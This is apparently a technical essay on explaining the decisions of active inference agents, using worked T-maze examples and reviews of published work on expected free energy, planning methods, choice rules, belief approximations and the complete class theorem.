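B entered an arm because it preferred an even chance of cheese or shock to the certainty of neither. Information did not affect this choice, since the cue would have provided just as much. C dislikes the gamble as A does, but its cue would have provided almost no information, and the information in the arm outweighed the risk of a shock. An observer who saw only the move could not tell B and C apart, but their models show that they made it for different reasons. To stop the gambling, a designer would have to change B's preferences, while for C it might be enough to repair the cue and correct its A table.

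The explanation also depends on which alternative the cue is compared with. Agent A chose the cue over an arm because the cue avoids the risk of a shock. Information doesn't explain that choice, because both options provide the same amount. The cue and staying put are equally good in terms of A's preferred outcomes, so A chose the cue over staying only for the information. "Agent A went to the cue because it was curious" therefore explains why A didn't stay put, but not why it didn't choose an arm.

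Risk and ambiguity divide the same scores differently. Ambiguity is zero for all of A's moves, so the cue's whole advantage over staying appears as lower risk (0.511 against 1.204). If risk stands for exploitation and ambiguity for exploration, as in Da Costa and colleagues' account, A went to the cue purely to exploit, even though it knew it would find no cheese there. This happens because A gives equal preferred probability to both arrows, so its risk falls when it expects to see each of them half the time. The risk term therefore includes the value of the information. Since the mixture of exploration and exploitation attributed to a choice depends on how the score is split, an explanation should state which split it uses. Preference cost and information gain are safer for a human reader, because here each term measures what its name suggests.

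Researchers in reinforcement learning independently came to explain choices by subtraction. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split an agent's reward into meaningful types, such as gold, treasure and cliffs, and the agent learns a separate value for each type. Their "reward difference explanation" subtracts one action's value from another's for each type. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies ten works that explain an action by the reward the agent expects, many of them by decomposing that reward, and sixteen that explain it by the states the agent expects to reach.

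One experiment by Juozapaitis and colleagues shows how such an explanation can go wrong. An agent in a small grid world stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate values showed that it expected to collect gold as well as the treasure if it did not go up. But the learning method had trained the gold value as if the agent sought only gold, so this value described a future that the agent would never pursue when acting on all its values together. The decomposition helped the researchers find the fault, but the values were wrong. A one-step active inference agent avoids this problem because it computes both terms directly from its model and they always add up to the score.

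There is some evidence that people can use explanations of this kind. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran two user studies and found decomposed rewards more useful for identifying an agent's priorities than a summary of its behaviour in decisive situations. Adding the summary helped when the agents' preferences differed only slightly. These were reinforcement learning agents whose rewards came in everyday categories. People would probably need more help to understand "information gain of 0.020" than "less gold".

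### Checking a verbal explanation against the scores

Da Costa and colleagues also explain an agent's choice in a T-maze, and their example shows why a verbal explanation should include the numbers. One arm pays $1,000 and the other loses $1,000. They report that their agent visits the cue because staying in the middle is more ambiguous and entering an arm risks the loss. By contrast, they say, an agent that maximises expected reward plus information gain cannot tell the safe option from the gamble.

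Neither reason follows from the maze as they describe it. In the middle, the agent observes only its own location, so the ambiguity there is zero, as it is at the cue. Their preferences place the gain and the loss equally far from the neutral outcome in log probability, so the average preference cost of an arm equals that of the cue. All three options therefore tie on a one-step score. The cue and an arm still tie when a second step is added, because the agent can leave an arm in their maze. The figure that specifies the preferences also seems to have its signs reversed, and an agent built from it as printed would seek the loss.

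With preferences over observations and exact beliefs, expected free energy is expected reward plus information gain, where the reward is the logarithm of the preferences. When the options are equally informative, the preferences therefore determine whether the agent gambles. Agent A's preference ratios make an even gamble worse than the neutral outcome. Agent B gambles because it prefers cheese to the neutral outcome by a factor of three and a half, but the neutral outcome to shock by a factor of only two. Da Costa and colleagues present risk aversion as a property of expected free energy and a reason to use it in applications such as robot-assisted surgery, but an auditor who wants a cautious agent has to check the preferences, C.

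### The smallest change that reverses the choice

A *counterfactual explanation* identifies something that, had it been different, would have changed the decision. With a written model, one can find it by editing an entry and computing the scores again. Agent C gambles because an arm scores 0.714 and the cue 1.184. For the cue to win, its information gain would have to exceed 1.204 − 0.714 = 0.490. The gain from a cue of reliability *r* is

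0.693 + *r* ln *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*)

This reaches 0.490 at *r* ≈ 0.949. A counterfactual explanation of C's move is therefore "it would have gone to the cue if it had believed the cue to be right at least 95% of the time". Believing the cue to be wrong at least 95% of the time would have had the same effect, but that is a larger change from 0.6.

The same search gives a different answer for B. Its cue is already perfect, so its preferences have to change instead, for instance by raising the preference for the neutral outcome from 0.2 to about 0.25 and rescaling the others. A better cue can change C's choice but not B's, so the counterfactuals confirm the result of the subtraction.

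But "smallest" needs a definition. Agent C would also go to its unreliable cue if its preferred probability of shock fell from 0.1 to about 0.04, with the others rescaled. That change is 0.06, compared with 0.35 for the cue's reliability, so a program that looked for the smallest numerical edit would attribute C's choice to its preferences, even though the cautious agent A has the same ones. The two changes are not comparable, because a probability in the A table describes how a cue works, while one in the C table describes how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. Someone therefore has to decide which entries the search may alter. An engineer who can replace the cue will want the answer about reliability, while an auditor checking the agent's goals will want the one about shock.

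Removing the traps does not affect a one-step agent, so the traps play no part in these explanations. They start to matter when the agent looks two steps ahead.

### Planning two steps ahead

With four actions and two steps there are 16 policies. The standard method scores each as a fixed sequence. As Wei explains, it predicts the states at each step as if the agent would not revise its beliefs or plan after the next observation.

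Agent A's best policy is therefore "cue, then cue", which has the lowest score, 0.511 + 0.511 = 1.02. "Cue, then right arm" scores 1.23, and any policy that starts with an arm scores 1.43. The agent would learn nothing from a second visit to a perfect cue, but the method counts the same bit of information twice because its prediction for the second step ignores what the agent will have learned at the first. In the full table that Van Oostrum and colleagues publish for a similar maze, "cue, then cue" is also the most probable policy, at 9.1%, ahead of the cue followed by a particular arm, at 8.3%. After reading the cue, their agent recomputes its scores and goes to the arm with the reward, so the leading policy explains its first move but is wrong about its second.

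The table is also a good test of whether an outsider can trace a published agent's choices. According to the text, the agent cannot leave an arm once it has entered, so its second action should then make no difference. But the table's probabilities for these cases vary from 4.1% to 8.3%. The preferences for reward, neutral and loss are described in the text as an unnormalised distribution with values 3, 2 and 1. Calculations closely match the table only if these values are treated as logarithms and the agent can leave the arms. The first move is the same either way, but a reader who built the agent from the text alone would get different probabilities.

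Wei contrasts the standard method with a "sophisticated" version, which predicts what the agent will believe after each possible observation and lets the agent choose its next action based on that belief. The table shows the best two-step score for each first move, with the traps kept in.

| Agent | Cue first | Arm first | Stay first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 2.12 | 1.72 |
| B | 1.27 | 1.97 | 2.25 |
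| C | 1.74 | 2.12 | 1.92 |

All three agents now go to the cue. B still favours the arm by 0.28 on the first step, but going to the cue lets it choose the right arm on the second, an advantage of 0.97. Without the traps, B gambles again because it can leave a bad arm. So B's preferences fully explained why it had gambled when A had not, but B had also gambled because it could not plan beyond its first move.

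Planning ahead also changes what information gain means in an explanation. A two-step agent that can react to the arrow would visit the cue even if its score had no information term, because knowing the side makes cheese more likely at the second step. For A's preferences, the cue would then have the lowest score, 1.71, compared with 2.41 for staying and 2.81 for an arm. Wei proves, under several assumptions, that the information term in the standard score partly compensates for not anticipating later observations. An explanation that attributes curiosity to an agent using the standard score may therefore be describing a substitute for planning ahead. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) finds that, when the agent can observe the state, the standard scheme can maximise reward one step ahead but not in general over longer horizons, while a recursive scheme can.

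### Why longer explanations are harder to read

Champion and colleagues note that the number of policies grows exponentially with the horizon. Four actions give 16 policies for two steps and more than a million for ten. Each policy has its own terms for every step. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, the score also includes two *novelty* terms, which measure how much the agent expects to learn about its A and B tables. Counting risk, ambiguity and both novelty terms at each step, plus the policy's variational free energy, each of the 256 policies in that study's grid world has up to 17 numbers. That makes up to 4,352 numbers for a single move. Some are zero because the agent always sees its tile, but the rest are still too many to serve as an explanation.

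Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such lists with a "minimal sufficient explanation". It keeps the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages of the chosen action, and then the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why each of those advantages was needed. For B's choice of the cue in the two-step plan, it keeps the lower preference cost on the second step as the advantage and the higher cost on the first as the disadvantage. This can shorten a list of dozens of terms considerably, but if every reason is necessary, none can be removed.

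Shortening does not help when the terms mislead because of how they interact. One example uses A's preferences and a cue of reliability 0.96, with two fixed steps and traps. The best policy is still "cue, then cue", at 1.36, against 1.43 for every policy that begins with an arm. But suppose the agent adds up the support for each first action over all policies, as the grid-world agents did. The traps make all four policies that begin with the left arm equivalent, yet each contributes its full support. Each arm then receives 28.5% of the total and the cue 27.0%, so the agent enters an arm. Subtracting the scores of the two best policies would explain choosing the cue, which the agent did not do. An explanation of its actual choice has to include the fact that it counted equivalent policies separately.

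Methods that make planning practical can make an agent's choices harder to explain. Standard agents evaluate every policy. To avoid this, *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) proposes searching a tree of possible futures. If the search leaves a policy unexamined, the agent has no score for it. The agent then didn't choose that policy because it never evaluated it, and this reason comes from the search and appears in neither model.

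The list of terms can also be too short. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) tested planning methods in three grid worlds. In some of these, a sensing action had no value except novelty, and only the method that accounted for novelty within the plan found those actions. An explanation that cited just preferences and hidden states would leave out the only reason for such an action. Nuijten and colleagues also show that a planner needs a separate correction, because without it a policy may look good when the agent has in effect assumed lucky events that its actions cannot bring about.

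### Whether these choices are traceable

Traceability, the weakest of the three readings of Da Costa and colleagues' claim, holds for these agents. One can change B's preferences or C's cue, predict the new scores by hand and identify which term reversed the decision. One can also explain why an edit had no effect, as with the traps at one step. These explanations are more than plausible stories told afterwards because their terms are the quantities the agent uses to compute its choice.

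This holds because the model, the score and the choice rule are all known. Wilson and colleagues attribute all odd behaviour to the model rather than the decision mechanism. But with A's tables and a cue of reliability 0.96, the agent goes to the cue if it plans one step ahead, and into an arm if it plans two fixed steps and pools its policies. Both agents minimise expected free energy in a recognised way. An explanation based only on their tables would be the same for both agents, and so wrong about one.

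Even a complete specification helps only if the explainer uses it. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) audits an agent that tracks demand in German electricity data and uses a language model to explain its actions. The agent computes its expected free energy at every step, but the language model never receives these values, so the reasons it gives for an action cannot come from comparing them.

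## Causes of behaviour outside the two models

Under reading (b) of the claim, completeness, two agents with the same generative model and the same history must act alike. One can test this by keeping the tables fixed and changing another part of the agent: the choice rule, the approximation used for beliefs, the objective that scores policies, or the planning method.

Da Costa and colleagues leave open how an agent's action is chosen from the probabilities of its possible decisions. In their procedure, either the agent executes its most probable decision or a researcher uses the probabilities to model behavioural data. The second option suits people and animals, who don't always repeat a choice. Two agents can have the same prediction and preference models even if one always executes its most probable decision and the other picks at random according to the same probabilities.

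### Choosing from the same scores

An agent that samples its moves first turns the scores into probabilities, usually with a function called the *softmax*:

P(move) = exp(−γ × score of the move) / sum of exp(−γ × score) over all moves

Here γ is the policy precision. At γ = 0 all moves are equally likely, and as γ grows the agent takes the best-scored move more often. For agent A and a precision of 1, the four exponentials are 0.600 for the cue, 0.490 for each arm and 0.300 for staying. They add up to 1.880, so the probability of choosing the cue is 0.600 / 1.880, or 32%. For a precision of 8, each score is multiplied by 8 before taking the exponential.

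| Move | Score | Best score only | Precision 1 | Precision 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.511 | 100% | 32% | 71% |
| Left arm | 0.714 | 0% | 26% | 14% |
| Right arm | 0.714 | 0% | 26% | 14% |
| Stay | 1.204 | 0% | 16% | 0.3% |

At precision 1, the cue is the most likely single move, but the agent enters one arm or the other 52% of the time. An agent with identical tables that always chooses the best-scoring move never gambles on an arm. The agent that samples its moves visits the cue on more than half of its first moves only if its precision is above about 3.8.

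This pair refutes completeness if the generative model consists of the prediction model and the preference model. Because moves are sampled, two copies of the same agent can also act differently by chance, so completeness could at most apply to the probabilities of the moves.

Sampling also affects explanations. If agent A enters an arm at precision 1, subtracting the scores gives reasons against the move it made. A correct explanation includes three facts: the agent scored the cue higher, the difference was small, and the agent's choice rule often picks a slightly worse move.

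Low precision and weak preferences have different effects, though an observer might mistake the first for the second. Precision multiplies the whole score, including the information gain, whereas stronger preferences change only the preference cost. Agent A stays at the start 10% of the time if its precision rises from 1 to 2, but 18% of the time if its precision remains at 1 and the logarithms of its preferences double.

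Other choice rules pool the policies that prescribe the same next action, including the rule that kept the grid-world agents in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* from failing. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* describes a standard scheme in which the agent applies the softmax to whole policies, adds up the resulting probabilities for each action, and takes the action with the largest total. In the recursive scheme, the agent samples only from the actions with the best score, so its choice is random only when actions tie.

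### Approximating the same beliefs

Bayes' rule gives a single answer, but an agent that cannot compute it has many approximations to choose from. The result depends on which distributions the agent may use and on how it measures their error. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian brains and the Rényi divergence*, replaced the usual Kullback-Leibler divergence with a family of divergences that has an adjustable parameter, α:

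D_α[ Q ‖ P ] = 1/(α − 1) × log of the sum over states of Q(s)^α × P(s)^(1 − α)

Q is the approximate belief and P the exact one. As α approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so an ordinary active inference agent has an α of 1.

Suppose the exact belief about some quantity has two equally large peaks, at 10 and 22, each with a standard deviation of 1, but the agent can only use a single bell curve. When α is close to 0, the best curve is *mass-covering*, meaning it spreads out to include everything that might be true. Its mean is 16 and its standard deviation is about 6, so the agent considers 16 the most likely value even though the exact belief practically rules it out. When α is very large, the best curve is *mode-seeking*, meaning it fits one peak closely and leaves out the other. The agent is then confident but has discarded half of the possibilities. With peaks this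 far apart, the best curve for the ordinary α of 1 also fits only one of them.

Sajid and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour with a *three-armed bandit*, a task in which an agent repeatedly picks one of three options with unknown payoffs. The first arm usually paid about 10, but 3% of the time it paid about 22. The second paid around 16, with a wider spread. The third usually paid about 18, but 3% of the time it paid about 10. The agents approximated their belief about each arm with a single bell curve, which they updated from up to 1,000 stored observations.

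In each round, an agent drew a value from its curve for each arm, divided it by the curve's variance, and pulled the arm with the highest result. Sajid and colleagues call this ratio of return to variability the Sharpe ratio, though the Sharpe ratio used in finance normally divides by the standard deviation. By their version, the third arm was the best, with a ratio of 6.20, compared with 2.03 for the first and 1.76 for the second.

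The simulations used six values of α: close to 0, 0.5, just below 1, 2, 10, and approaching infinity. Each simulation ran 20 times, with each agent playing 4,000 rounds. All agents had the same priors and differed only in α. *Regret* was the total shortfall in the ratio compared with always pulling the third arm. Agents with α just below 1 or equal to 2 had the lowest regret, and those at the two extremes had the highest.

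At the upper extreme, the agent's curve for the first arm settled on the small peak at 22. If every curve has a variance of 1, the first arm's ratio is about 22 and the third arm's is about 18, so the agent prefers the wrong arm. It would have preferred the third arm if the curve had settled on the main peak at 10. Sajid and colleagues attribute the poor results at the lower extreme to curves that were too wide.

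The result at the upper extreme may have a second cause outside the model, besides α. Sajid and colleagues found two optima for very large α, and the settings in their appendix start each curve at a mean of 25, which is closer to the small peak. The peak the agent found may therefore have depended on where its search began.

The study has two limits as evidence about active inference. First, its agents chose by the Sharpe ratio rather than by expected free energy. Sajid and colleagues expect a similar effect with expected free energy but did not simulate it. Second, α makes no difference if the agent can represent the exact belief, because that belief then minimises every divergence in the family. An agent in the T-maze that represents its belief about the cheese with one probability can always do this.

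However, agents with written tables often use a cruder approximation, called *mean-field*, which keeps a separate belief for each time step and treats these beliefs as independent. That is enough to make α matter in the maze. Suppose agent A is at the start and holds one belief about where the cheese is now and another about where it will be after the next move. The cheese never changes sides, so the exact belief assigns a probability of one half each to "left, then left" and "right, then right". The mean-field approximation, with two separate fifty-fifty beliefs, assigns a quarter to each of four combinations, two of which are impossible.

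If α is below one half, the divergence is lowest when both beliefs stay at fifty-fifty. If α is above one half, it is lowest when both beliefs are certain of the same side, because any other beliefs would give some probability to the impossible combinations. An agent with an α of 0.4 therefore goes to the cue as before. An agent with the ordinary α of 1 that finds the minimum is certain of a side without evidence. It scores the moves as if it had already read the arrow, so it enters the arm on that side, which is the wrong arm half the time.

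Both agents have the same tables and use expected free energy. The tables don't determine which side the second agent becomes certain of, since certainty about either side is an equally good approximation. A builder can avoid the problem with exact updating, which *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) uses for its planning agents. An auditor who has only the tables can't tell whether the builder used exact updating.

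### Scoring the same predictions differently

Researchers have proposed several objectives for active inference agents. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues, 2021) lists expected free energy, the free energy of the expected future, the generalised free energy and the predicted, or Bethe, free energy. An agent can conveniently minimise the Bethe free energy by passing messages between the parts of its model, but this objective gives the agent no reason to seek information. Van de Laar and colleagues gave it one by making the planner treat each predicted outcome as a definite observation that the agent will make, without changing the generative model. In their simulated T-maze, the resulting agent collected reward in more versions of the task than an agent that used expected free energy.

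Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, places several objectives on one scale. In the terms used for the maze agents, the score becomes

preference cost − *w* × information gain

where *w* is a weight. At *w* = 1 this is expected free energy, and at *w* = 0 the agent cares only about preferred outcomes. Agent C, whose cue is right 60% of the time, enters an arm at *w* = 1. The cue scores 1.204 − 0.020*w* and an arm 1.407 − 0.693*w*, so for any weight between 0 and 0.30 the agent goes to the cue. A designer who made this agent less curious would thus see it visit the information point more often, because the arm was the more informative option and the cue is merely safe.

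Kouw's own agent computes the weight itself, rather than having the designer set it. It chooses the weight so that it expects at least as much information as the entropy of its preferences. The weight is 0 if this requirement is already met, and rises to a cap of 1,000 if no policy can meet it. Vague preferences have a higher entropy than sharp ones, so changing such an agent's preferences can also change how much it values information.

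Kouw compared planners in a T-maze over 200 trials. Each agent could make three moves, and the better arm gave a reward 98% of the time. An agent using expected free energy always visited the cue first and reached the better arm in two moves. A planner called Q-MDP, which used the same model of the maze, reached that arm in 82% of trials. Q-MDP averages the values of actions over the agent's current beliefs and assumes its uncertainty will disappear without any effort, so it assigns no value to gathering information. When Kouw fixed the weight at 1 and gave his own planner and the expected free energy planner the same preferences, the two assigned the same policy probabilities on every occasion, to within rounding error.

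Friston and colleagues show how much the objective alone can change behaviour. They put a simulated rat in a maze of 64 squares, some of which gave a mild shock. The rat did not know which, and it had no preferred location. When they scored its actions by expected free energy, it visited nearly every square in 64 moves. When they scored them only by preferred outcomes, it returned to its starting square after the first move and stayed there. The rat's dislike of shocks and its uncertainty about their locations were the same in both cases, though an observer might well describe it as timid in the second.

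Nuijten and colleagues (2026) give the clearest current account. They separate three choices that a designer makes: the generative model; the role of each variable, such as whether the agent controls or observes it; and the objective. They start from the ordinary variational free energy of a model that includes preferences, then add different entropy terms to produce different objectives. They attribute everything specific to active inference to these added terms. One term turns the calculation into proper planning. Others make the agent compare whole distributions of outcomes with its preferences, as in the calculation of risk, and seek informative observations.

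Each result in the three grid worlds comes from 1,000 episodes. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes and can use a move to scan, which makes its sensors accurate from then on. In RockSample, it can check whether a rock is good, collect it for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster.

| Terms added to the objective | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
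|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and risk | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| All (expected free energy) | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In RockSample, the agent with the full objective retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks. The other three walked straight to the exit in every episode, because collecting an unchecked rock had a negative expected reward and their objective gave checking no value. A preference for the exit over the rocks doesn't explain the difference, since the successful agent had the same preferences. Nuijten and colleagues also tuned a numerical setting called damping separately for each method and environment, so the objective wasn't the only difference, but damping is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

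### Planning over actions or over beliefs

Even with the same objective, standard and sophisticated agents look ahead differently, because only the sophisticated agent plans how it will respond to what it learns. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) defines a sophisticated agent's score for an action as the action's preference penalty minus its information gain, plus the average score of the actions that would follow. It extends the method to two agents, with the search alternating between the planner's possible actions and the other agent's.

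Maze agents B and C can be used to isolate the effect of the planning method. The table below gives the best score for each kind of first move, with the agents' models, the traps and a two-step horizon held fixed.

| Agent | Planning method | Cue first | Arm first | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Fixed sequences | 1.55 | 1.27 | Arm |
| B | Sophisticated | 1.27 | 1.97 | Cue |
| C | Fixed sequences | 1.90 | 1.43 | Arm |
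| C | Sophisticated | 1.74 | 2.12 | Cue |

Both agents switch from an arm to the cue. The scores for fixed sequences favour the arm because they include its information twice, as they did with agent A's cue.

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* identifies a related weakness of the standard scheme. When the scheme pools policies, it includes courses of action that the agent would later reject, so a first action can look worse because of bad continuations that the agent would never choose.

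Friston and colleagues compared sophisticated and unsophisticated agents in a simulated T-maze with a cue that was right 95% of the time. When the cue location was made slightly unpleasant, a sophisticated agent with a horizon of two moves still went there and then collected the reward. An unsophisticated agent stayed at the start throughout and learned nothing. But the unsophisticated agent looked only one move ahead, so the two agents differed in horizon as well as method.

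The planning horizon has a large effect of its own. In another of their simulations, a rat knew where all the shocks were in the maze of 64 squares and preferred to be near the centre. With a horizon of one or three moves, it got stuck at a barrier of shocks close to the centre, because every way round first led away from the goal. With a horizon of four, it took the shortest path. An observer might mistake the stuck rat's short horizon for too much fear of shocks or too little preference for the centre.

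Planners that can't search every possible future also need rules about what to leave out. Friston and colleagues' search abandons a branch when the probability of the action or the observation that leads to it falls below 1/16. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) finds that such a search still becomes unmanageable even at fairly short horizons. It instead proposes dynamic programming, which works backwards from the preferred states.

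The threshold can cause the agent to overlook a danger that its model contains. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of taking the agent into a harmless-looking corridor that leads to a severe shock one move later. Since 5% is below the threshold of 1/16, the search stops at the corridor and the score leaves out the shock. At 7%, the score would include it. The agent's B table gives the correct probability in both cases, so an auditor who read it would reasonably assume that the agent had taken the shock into account.

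### Whether the rest can count as part of the model

Proponents can reply that these examples define the generative model too narrowly. In Friston and colleagues' formulation, the model includes a prior over policies that contains both the agent's habits and expected free energy. Policy precision scales expected free energy, so it can go into the same prior. Always choosing the policy with the best score is then the limiting case of sampling with unlimited precision. The model can also include the horizon, as the length of the paths it covers. On this view, agents with precisions of 1 and 8 have different generative models, so we should expect them to act differently.

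This wider definition is legitimate, and it answers the objection for precision, horizon and habits. It does so by adding to what an auditor must inspect. Someone who has only the prediction model and the preference model still can't tell whether the agent will go to the cue.

The agent's objective is harder to build into the generative model. In earlier work, Nuijten and colleagues added the drive to seek information to the model as "epistemic priors", so that minimising variational free energy on the enlarged model would also work towards minimising expected free energy. But these priors depend on the agent's approximate beliefs about the future, which in turn depend on the priors, so no one can write them down in advance as a fixed table or read them without running the agent. A method that recomputed them between rounds of inference as if they were ordinary priors, and that left out novelty,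 succeeded in 5.0% of the Wumpus World episodes, compared with 40.7% for the joint method.

The approximation of beliefs is the most difficult case because it is not a prediction, a preference or a prior over policies. An explanation in terms of the model might still lose nothing if every change in the approximation were equivalent to some change in the priors. Sajid and colleagues tested this equivalence on a simple model with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. They varied α with the priors fixed, then fixed α at its ordinary value and varied two parameters of a prior on precision (how narrow the distribution of the hidden state is). They compared how the quantity to be minimised depended on the mean and width of the approximate belief. The two matched as α approached 1, as they must. For other values of α, no change of priors clearly corresponded to the change of α in most cases.

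This counts only slightly against the defence. In the model where Sajid and colleagues varied α, the exact belief and the approximation are both bell curves, so by their own argument every α leads to the same final belief. The test shows that α and the priors change the search for that belief in different ways. It can't show that no prior would reproduce a change in behaviour caused by α, because an agent that completed the search would behave the same at every α. Sajid and colleagues themselves call for tests on more complex systems.

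The maze gives firmer evidence that a changed prior and a changed approximation are different causes, even where they lead to the same action. Take the mean-field agent that became certain, without evidence, that the cheese was on the left. An agent with exact beliefs makes the same first move if its prior, D, is changed so that it starts out certain of the left. But suppose an experimenter then places both agents at a cue that is correct 95% of the time, and the arrow points right. The mean-field agent still has a fifty-fifty prior, so it recomputes its beliefs and becomes certain of the right. The agent with the altered D remains certain of the left, since Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

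### When identical models guarantee identical behaviour

Completeness does hold if the two agents share more than their models:

- **The same objective.** This includes the weight on information gain, and whether preferences concern states or observations.
- **The same inference method.** Both agents must choose from the same family of distributions, measure error in the same way, and start and stop their search for the best approximation at the same points.
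- **The same planning method.** The horizon and any rule for abandoning branches must match.
- **The same choice rule.** This covers policy precision, the pooling of policies and the way of breaking ties.
- **The same observations.** Two copies of an agent that each read a cue with a reliability of 0.8 will see different arrows 32% of the time, and may then enter different arms.

If any step involves chance, the agents also need the same random draws. Otherwise, only the probabilities of their actions should match. Chance can affect inference as well as choice. The bandit agents of Sajid and colleagues used 300 random samples in each update, so two runs with the same α could arrive at slightly different beliefs. Agents that learn must also start with the same memory of earlier trials.

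Some of these conditions matter less for simple agents. If both agents compute exact beliefs, the method they use doesn't matter. If they look only one step ahead, standard and sophisticated planning give the same scores. A company that runs many agents on the same software with the same settings meets most of the conditions automatically. If two of its agents receive the same observations and consistently act differently, the company can look for the cause in their models.

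## Whether every behaviour fits some generative model

The agents described so far have models that somebody wrote. Proponents of active inference also apply the framework to people, animals and neural networks, for which nobody wrote a model, and some claim that it can describe any agent. If they are right, an explanation in terms of predictions and preferences is always available, but it may tell us little. The universal claim rests on a theorem from statistics and a derivation from physics.

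### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald proved the first results of this kind in the 1940s. They concern someone who does not know the state of the world, makes an observation and then picks an action. A *decision rule* specifies the action for each observation, and may choose the action partly at random. Each action has a loss in each state, so every rule has an average loss in every state. (Statisticians call this average "risk", but it is not the risk in expected free energy.) One rule *dominates* another if its average loss is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. A *Bayes rule* minimises the average loss for some prior over the states.

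Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, give the simplest version of the theorem. If there are finitely many states and all losses are finite, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. Conversely, every Bayes rule whose prior gives each state nonzero probability is admissible.

Suppose an agent in the maze must enter an arm after one look at the worn cue, which points to the cheese four times in five. Cheese has a loss of 0 and a shock has a loss of 1.

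| Rule | Average loss, cheese on the left | Average loss, cheese on the right | Priors for "left" that make it a Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0 | 1 | 0.8 or more |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 or less |
| Follow the arrow | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Go against the arrow | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

Admissibility excludes the last two rules, because following the arrow is better regardless of where the cheese is. It still allows some rules that look foolish, such as always going left. That rule ignores a fairly good cue, but no rule does better when the cheese is on the left.

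The last two rules can be optimal if the losses or the cue's reliability are allowed to change. An agent that wants the shock should go against the arrow, and so should one that believes the arrow is wrong four times in five. If the arrow carries no information and both sides are equally likely, tossing a coin is as good as any other rule. An observer who can choose both the agent's goals and its beliefs about the cue can therefore make any rule in the table optimal.

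Some statements of the theorem leave out the condition of admissibility. Friston (2022), in *Computational psychiatry*, states that for any behaviour and any reward function there are priors that make the behaviour optimal. But if an agent in the maze wants cheese and understands the cue, yet goes against the arrow, no prior about the cheese makes its behaviour optimal. Friston's version needs either the condition of admissibility or a definition of "priors" that includes beliefs about how the cue works. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston, 2022) keeps the condition.

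The theorem also weakens when the unknown state is a continuous quantity. Using the sample mean to estimate the centre of a bell curve is admissible, but no prior makes it a Bayes rule. It is only the limit of Bayes rules with wider and wider priors. With several quantities to estimate, such a limit may not be admissible. Duanmu and Roy restore the link between admissible and Bayes rules by allowing infinitely small probabilities. It is hard to regard such probabilities as anyone's beliefs.

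Finally, the theorem is about expected loss, whereas an active inference agent also values information. The two arms of the maze are equally informative, so here the same priors work for an active inference agent and for one that only minimises expected loss. When some actions reveal more than others, a prior that makes a choice optimal for one agent may not make it optimal for the other.

### The derivation from physics

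Da Costa and colleagues do not assume that the agent is rational. They treat the agent and its environment as one system and divide its path through time into external states *s*, observations *o* and actions *a*. They make three assumptions:

- The agent and its environment evolve together as a stochastic process, so a single probability distribution P covers all their possible paths.
- The agent is "precise", meaning that the path of the external states, described in enough detail, fixes everything the agent observes and does.
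- The possible paths are countable, as they are when the numbers of states and time steps are finite.

The second assumption, that the external path alone determines what the agent does, is stronger than it looks. Da Costa and colleagues justify it by saying that people, unlike small particles, obey classical mechanics. But in classical mechanics the future follows from the state of the agent and the environment together. They also include the nervous system in what the external path determines, so the same person could not have had two different trains of thought in exactly the same surroundings.

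They then call P(s, o | a) the agent's predictions and P(s, o) its preferences. Both depend on what has happened so far, but the formulas below omit this dependence. E is the average over the external paths and observations predicted under the actions *a*.

1. The quantity −log P(a) depends only on the actions, so taking its average E leaves it unchanged.
2. Because P(s, o, a) = P(s, o | a) × P(a), it equals E[ log P(s, o | a) − log P(s, o, a) ].
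3. Factorising both probabilities gives E[ log P(s | a) − log P(s, o) + log P(o | s, a) − log P(a | s, o) ].
4. The external path fixes the observations and the actions, so the last two probabilities are 1 and their logarithms are 0.
5. This leaves −log P(a) = E[ log P(s | a) − log P(s, o) ], which is the expected free energy.
6. Because P(s, o) = P(s) × P(o | s), the expected free energy splits into the risk, D[ P(s | a) ‖ P(s) ], and the ambiguity, which is the average of H[ P(o | s) ].

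The algebra is correct, and it means that the agent is more likely to take actions with lower expected free energy. But the assumption behind step 4 also applies to step 6. If the external path fixes the observations, P(o | s) is 1 for the observation that occurs, and the entropy of this distribution is zero. The ambiguity is therefore zero for every action, and all of −log P(a) is risk. Da Costa and colleagues find a mixture of exploitation (risk) and exploration (ambiguity) in all behaviour, but under their assumptions the mixture contains no exploration.

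A coarser description of the world would restore the ambiguity. If the maze's state omits whatever makes the worn cue fail, the arrow is uncertain even when the state is known. But then the external path no longer fixes the observations, and the two terms in step 4 need not cancel.

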